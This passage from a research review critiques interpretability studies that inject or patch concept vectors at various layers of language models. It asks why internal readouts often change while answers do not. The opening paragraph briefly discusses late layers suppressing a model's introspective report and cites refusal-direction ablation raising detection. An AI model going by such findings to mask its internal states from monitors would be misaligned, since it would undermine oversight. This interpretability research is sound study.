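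Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the last layers may suppress the report because training discourages models from claiming unusual abilities. They cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which found that removing directions associated with refusal from Gemma-3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If the same mechanism operates in Qwen, the injection layer is not why it answers "no". But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues always injected across the same band of layers, so they couldn't check whether a different band would have produced a "yes".

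## Concepts that can be read but do not move the answer

When a decoder finds an injected concept but the model still gives its usual answer, depth is only one possible reason. The output may barely respond to the injected direction, later layers may no longer use that token or may undo the change, or the change may be too small to alter the top answer. More than one of these reasons could explain why a joy vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni had almost no effect on its replies. Several other experiments point to a more specific cause, and in one of them a late edit changes the answer while earlier edits do not.

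### Mortgage decisions and the applicant's name

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer model, approve or deny each mortgage application in 1,500 pairs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, with one associated with Black applicants and the other with White applicants. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

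The two groups still differed internally. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted one group's average state from the other's at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its decision. The length of this difference grew from almost nothing at the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then fell to about 8 at the last layer. They interpret the growth as amplification of a racial signal and the fall as a final safeguard.

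Both interpretations are doubtful. The difference was about 1% of the length of the residual stream at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew only about as fast as the stream between them. The fall may come from the software library, which normally records the last state after the final normalisation. That step would shrink any difference, whatever it represented.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and moved them towards the Black average by adding the difference, multiplied by up to 40, at every second layer. The strongest injection turned almost all the approvals into denials at layers 18–24, but had little effect at early and late layers.

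The researchers did not match the lengths of their vectors, but the middle and late injections had roughly equal relative norms. At both layer 24 and layer 46, the natural difference was about 1% in relative norm, and the injection multiplied it by 40, to about 0.4. So a vector that was too short can't explain the failure at layer 46, though it could explain the failure at the earliest layers, where the natural difference was close to zero.

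A likelier explanation for the late failure is that the model already treated the groups equally. This close to the output, the average difference between the groups must be almost neutral between approval and denial, or the model would have favoured one group. Multiplying that difference by forty leaves it roughly neutral, unless the remaining layers respond in a strongly nonlinear way. This can't fully explain the results for every model, because Qwen2.5-14B also treated the groups equally, yet its later layers were the sensitive ones.

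The effect in Gemma was also stronger in one direction. Moving denied applications with Black-associated names towards the White average rarely produced an approval. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as a directional bias, but this test started from denials and the other from approvals. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of all applications, so any strong disturbance might push it towards denial. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black-associated names were easier to flip than those with White-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, injection at the sensitive layers left less than half the probability on the two permitted answers, so its decisions there mean little.

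Tripathy and Buckmann recorded only which of the two answers scored higher, and they took no readout after the injection. A late injection might have changed the model's confidence without changing its answer.

### Moving a late vector to an earlier layer

If late layers contain the difference between the groups but don't use it, injecting that difference at a layer that does use it might still have an effect. Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and injected them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late difference is a usable signal rather than accumulated noise.

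The imported vector may have worked better just because it was longer. Its length was 1,200, so multiplying it by ten gives 12,000. Layer 24's own vector would need a length of 300 to match that at the highest strength of 40, and the difference was only beginning to grow at that layer.

The controls don't settle this, because the vectors made from two sets of names from the same racial group flipped far fewer decisions but were also much shorter. A random vector of length 12,000 or the original vector with its sign reversed would have been a better control.

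*Hopping Too Late* (2024) had already copied states from later layers into earlier ones, using two-step questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A model has to identify John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. If it identifies him too late, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name may already have run. Copying the later state into an earlier layer lets the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This is an upper estimate of the benefit because it allows a different choice of layers for each question.

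Later work supports the idea that each step has its own range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues edited one intermediate result at a time in Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic, and each edit worked only around the depth where that result became readable. But an attempt to repeat their two-step factual experiments in Qwen3.6-27B found no clear gap between the steps. It is still uncertain how often models fail because the first step finishes too late.

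### Judgments of blame

When a concept injected at a late layer fails to change the answer, one possible explanation is that the model doesn't use the token where it was injected. Injecting at the token where the answer forms rules this out. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) injected concepts at that token in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models read stories with a bad outcome, reasoned step by step and rated a character's responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". In one story, a platoon leader orders a strike on a building that he knows has workers inside, but his general doesn't know about them.

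The researchers trained probes for five attributes: whether the character acted intentionally, acted freely, knew what could happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The probes for intention and duty reached nearly 90% accuracy in the larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy generally rose until the middle layers and stayed high after that.

They then removed from each probe's direction what it shared with the other four, and injected the remainder at the single token where the model gave its rating. As controls, they used random directions and directions from probes trained on shuffled labels, all of the same length. Five models, two kinds of judgment and five attributes gave 50 combinations at each depth. The injection passed their tests in 6 combinations at 20% depth, 33 at 60% and 9 at the final layer.

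An injection along a probe's direction raises that probe's score almost by definition, so in most of the failures at the final layer, the injection probably changed the readout but not the answer. Yu and colleagues did not measure the readout again to confirm this.

The criterion for success was also strict. The most probable rating had to move in the predicted direction for significantly more than half the questions, and where it could move both up and down, the injections in both directions had to work. The late injections may have changed the probabilities of the ratings without changing which rating was most probable.

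Because the vectors have equal lengths, each injection can be compared with its controls, but not with injections at layers where the residual stream has a larger norm. The decline was also not uniform, since Llama-3.2-1B still passed several tests at its final layer.

### Image tokens that later layers no longer use

For a concept injected earlier in the prompt, a late injection may simply come after attention has read that token.

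Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, studied this in LLaVA-Next 7B, a language model that receives a picture as a series of image tokens. They trained probes on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to recognise a picture's category from the average state of its image tokens. The probes worked well throughout the model.

The steering vector was the average state for one category minus the average for another, and it was added at every image token. With a pizza vector, the model described a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic scene. The description was still set outdoors, so the model had combined the injected pizza with what was in the picture, rather than just becoming more likely to say "pizza".

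Steering with 50 such vectors became less effective with depth. Rajaram and colleagues compared injections of the same magnitude, and if that means the same absolute length at every layer, the deeper injections changed the direction of the state less. Their second test avoids this problem by setting every image token to zero at one layer, which removes the state. Another language model then judged the resulting descriptions. Zeroing the tokens in the early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 of 32 made almost no difference.

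However, the judge scored only whether the text was coherent. A model that has lost the image information can still write a fluent description of the wrong thing, so the test doesn't show that the descriptions remained correct. The grey-image experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues partly fills this gap, because it located the transfer out of the image tokens before 40% depth in Gemma-3-27B. That is fairly consistent with the result for LLaVA-Next, where layer 12 is at about 38% depth.

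A probe that detects the category at layer 25 is therefore probably reading information that the model has already copied elsewhere. Changing that information at layer 25 should change the probe's output but not the description. Rajaram and colleagues took their readouts from unedited images, so they didn't observe this directly.

### Happiness that fades after a few layers

Two of the experiments do track the readout after an injection. One, *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate a story's happiness from 0 to 10 after each sentence. It averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which can reveal a change too small to alter the most likely rating.

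The short-lived change described earlier, which probes at later layers tracked, came from injecting a probe's weights at layer 8 of 32. The lasting change came from injecting at each of layers 7–14, which added a vector eight times instead of once. The change may therefore have lasted because more layers were injected, because more was injected in total, or both.

The researchers say that later layers corrected the injection at a single layer. But when they made the vector from a difference between averages, injecting it at one layer was enough to change the ratings. If later layers simply restored the original estimate of happiness, they should have cancelled the effect of that vector too. The probe's weights may have been a poor direction to inject.

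Suppose, for example, that the first entry of the state is happiness plus three times some irrelevant quantity, and the second entry is that quantity alone. A perfect probe for happiness has the weights (1, −3), because subtracting three times the second entry from the first leaves only happiness. The averages for happy and sad stories differ only in the first entry, so the difference between them points along (1, 0).

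| Injected vector, length 1 | Rise in the probe's score | Rise in the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Along the probe's weights | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Along the difference between averages | 1 | 1 |

If later layers respond mainly to the first entry, the probe's own direction has the larger effect on the readout but the smaller effect on the answer. Injecting probe weights can therefore produce a gap between readout and behaviour at any layer.

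The injection at layer 8 was also an early one, so its fading is little guide to what happens near the output.

### A changed speaker and the same mistakes

In other cases the change lasts but makes little difference to the output. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested three speech recognisers, each with 24 layers in its encoder, the part that processes the sound. The recognisers make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. The researchers moved the recognisers' internal states for a group with more errors towards those for a group with fewer, then counted the wrong words in the transcripts and ran probes at the layers after the injection.

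| Recogniser and intended change | Clips the next probe assigned to the target group | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.76% → 36.88% |
| Whisper, male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.81% → 12.57% |
| HuBERT, teenagers to people in their forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.62% → 27.18% |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | 11.96% → 11.27% |

In Wav2Vec2, the effect of the layer 4 injection on the probes had almost vanished by the last layer, much as the happiness vector faded. In Whisper, however, the probe at the last encoder layer still classified 97% of the men's clips as women's, compared with 5% normally. The error rate fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

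Fading can't explain the Whisper result. The recogniser may hardly use the speaker's sex to choose words, or the injected direction may carry only the part of that information that the probe detects. Men's recordings could also have more errors for other reasons, such as their content or sound quality, which changing the speaker's apparent sex would not correct. The Whisper result shows the same kind of mismatch as a swap from Spanish to French, which changed the language Claude named but not the language in which it continued the text.

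The largest reduction in errors came with the smallest change in the probe reading, though that case had only 36 recordings. Bourrel and colleagues chose these settings after a wide search, so even the small improvements may be partly luck. They also didn't compare against a systematic set of random directions. But their main negative result doesn't depend on the improvements being real, because the probe readings shifted enormously while the error rates barely changed.

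### The right information, used in the wrong way

A model may also use the information it has but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and compared their answers with probes on their internal states.

Given one human and one AI newspaper passage picked at random, a typical probe gave the AI passage the higher "AI" score about 97% of the time, a figure converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores. Scoring Qwen3-8B's own answers by the relative probability of "AI" and "human" put the AI passage higher only about 24% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was using relevant features, but they made the wrong answer more likely.

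In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same top answer for more than 95% of the texts, and the reversal appeared only in the probabilities.

On short chat messages, most of the fine-tuned models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although these features were more typical of the human messages in this collection. Even the probes did not reveal one general concept of authorship. In the Gemma models, a probe trained on newspaper passages tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones. An "AI-written" vector made from newspapers might therefore push a model towards "human" when injected into a chat.

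Laubrock also patched states between versions of the same model from before and after fine-tuning on example dialogues. Before fine-tuning, Apertus 8B ranked pairs of textbook summaries correctly about 62% of the time, and afterwards 49%. These are the results of patching at layer 16 of 32:

| Patched states | Original model, 62% | Fine-tuned model, 49% |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | 62% | 47% |
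| The question and answer cue after the text | 38% | 61% |

By the middle of the model, the states of the question and answer cue carried the difference between the two versions, and the states of the text no longer did. The question and answer cue continued to carry part of the difference up to the last layer. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text had also contributed. Here too, the layers that seem to matter depend on which tokens a researcher edits.

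Fine-tuning can also close such a gap. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered poorly until fine-tuning. The late layers in these models could turn the information into the right answer, but only with different processing.

Laubrock applied the probes to the unpatched models, so the results are evidence about how models use what they represent. They don't show whether an injection would change the probe readout.

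### A late edit that changes the move

Late edits are not always weak. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to play noughts and crosses, then patched its state on one board with its state from another. They used 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opponent's piece, which changed the best move.

Without patching, the model played the best move for its own board in 72 cases and the best move for the other board in 10. Replacing its state at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 made it play the best move for the other board in 66 cases. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change its moves.

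This is expected from the architecture when patching at the answer position. Replacing the whole state there after the last layer would reproduce the other run's next token exactly. The model finds the best move only about 72% of the time, so 66 out of 100 is already close to the most a patch could achieve. After a patch at layer 21 or below, later attention layers could still bring in information about the real board from the prompt and override the imported state.

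The patch could therefore have imported a finished move instead of a description of the board. One control makes this less certain. If the state at layer 25 contained a finished move, patching from an unrelated board should have transferred that board's move too, but according to the paper's appendix, it did so in only 12 of 100 cases. However, the last layers may suppress a move that doesn't fit the real board, for instance because the square is occupied. The main text also reports only that the unrelated board "moves the prediction" in 12 cases, which may not mean that its move transferred.

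In the same model, Nagar and Tan injected a single concept, whose turn it was. A probe could read this concept perfectly. The model outputs 1–9 for X's moves and 10–18 for O's, so a successful injection should have switched its answer from one range to the other. The answer never switched, at any of six layers or at any strength. Random directions of the same length did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so injections of that size could affect it.

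The two results differ more because of what the researchers changed than because of how deep in the model they changed it. A late patch also carries over any answer that has already formed, so it can change the output of a model even when adding a readable concept does not.

### Has anyone measured both?

No published experiment seems to inject a concept late in a language model, match its size to an earlier injection, and then measure both a readout and the answer. These are the measurements in the studies above:

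| Study | Where the edit took place | Readout after the edit? | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Layers 0–46 of 48 | No | Higher-scoring of two answers |
| Yu and colleagues | 20% depth to the final layer | No | Highest-scoring of four ratings |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Image tokens at several layers | No | A judge's scores for the text |
| *Stories in Space* | Layer 8, or layers 7–14, of 32 | Yes, at later layers | Average rating, weighted by probability |
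| Bourrel and colleagues | Single encoder layers, such as 4 and 12 of 24 | Yes, at later layers | Errors in the transcript |
| Laubrock | Layers 2–32 of 32 | No | Relative probability of two answers |
| Nagar and Tan | Layers 13, 17, 21 and 25 of 28 for patching | No | The move played |

Three experiments from earlier sections each lack a measurement or a control. Wang and colleagues did not run a decoder after injecting joy, Raimondi and Gabbrielli did not match the sizes of their injections, and Rubin and colleagues compared the probe with the model's answers only for injections at layers 0 and 6 of 64.
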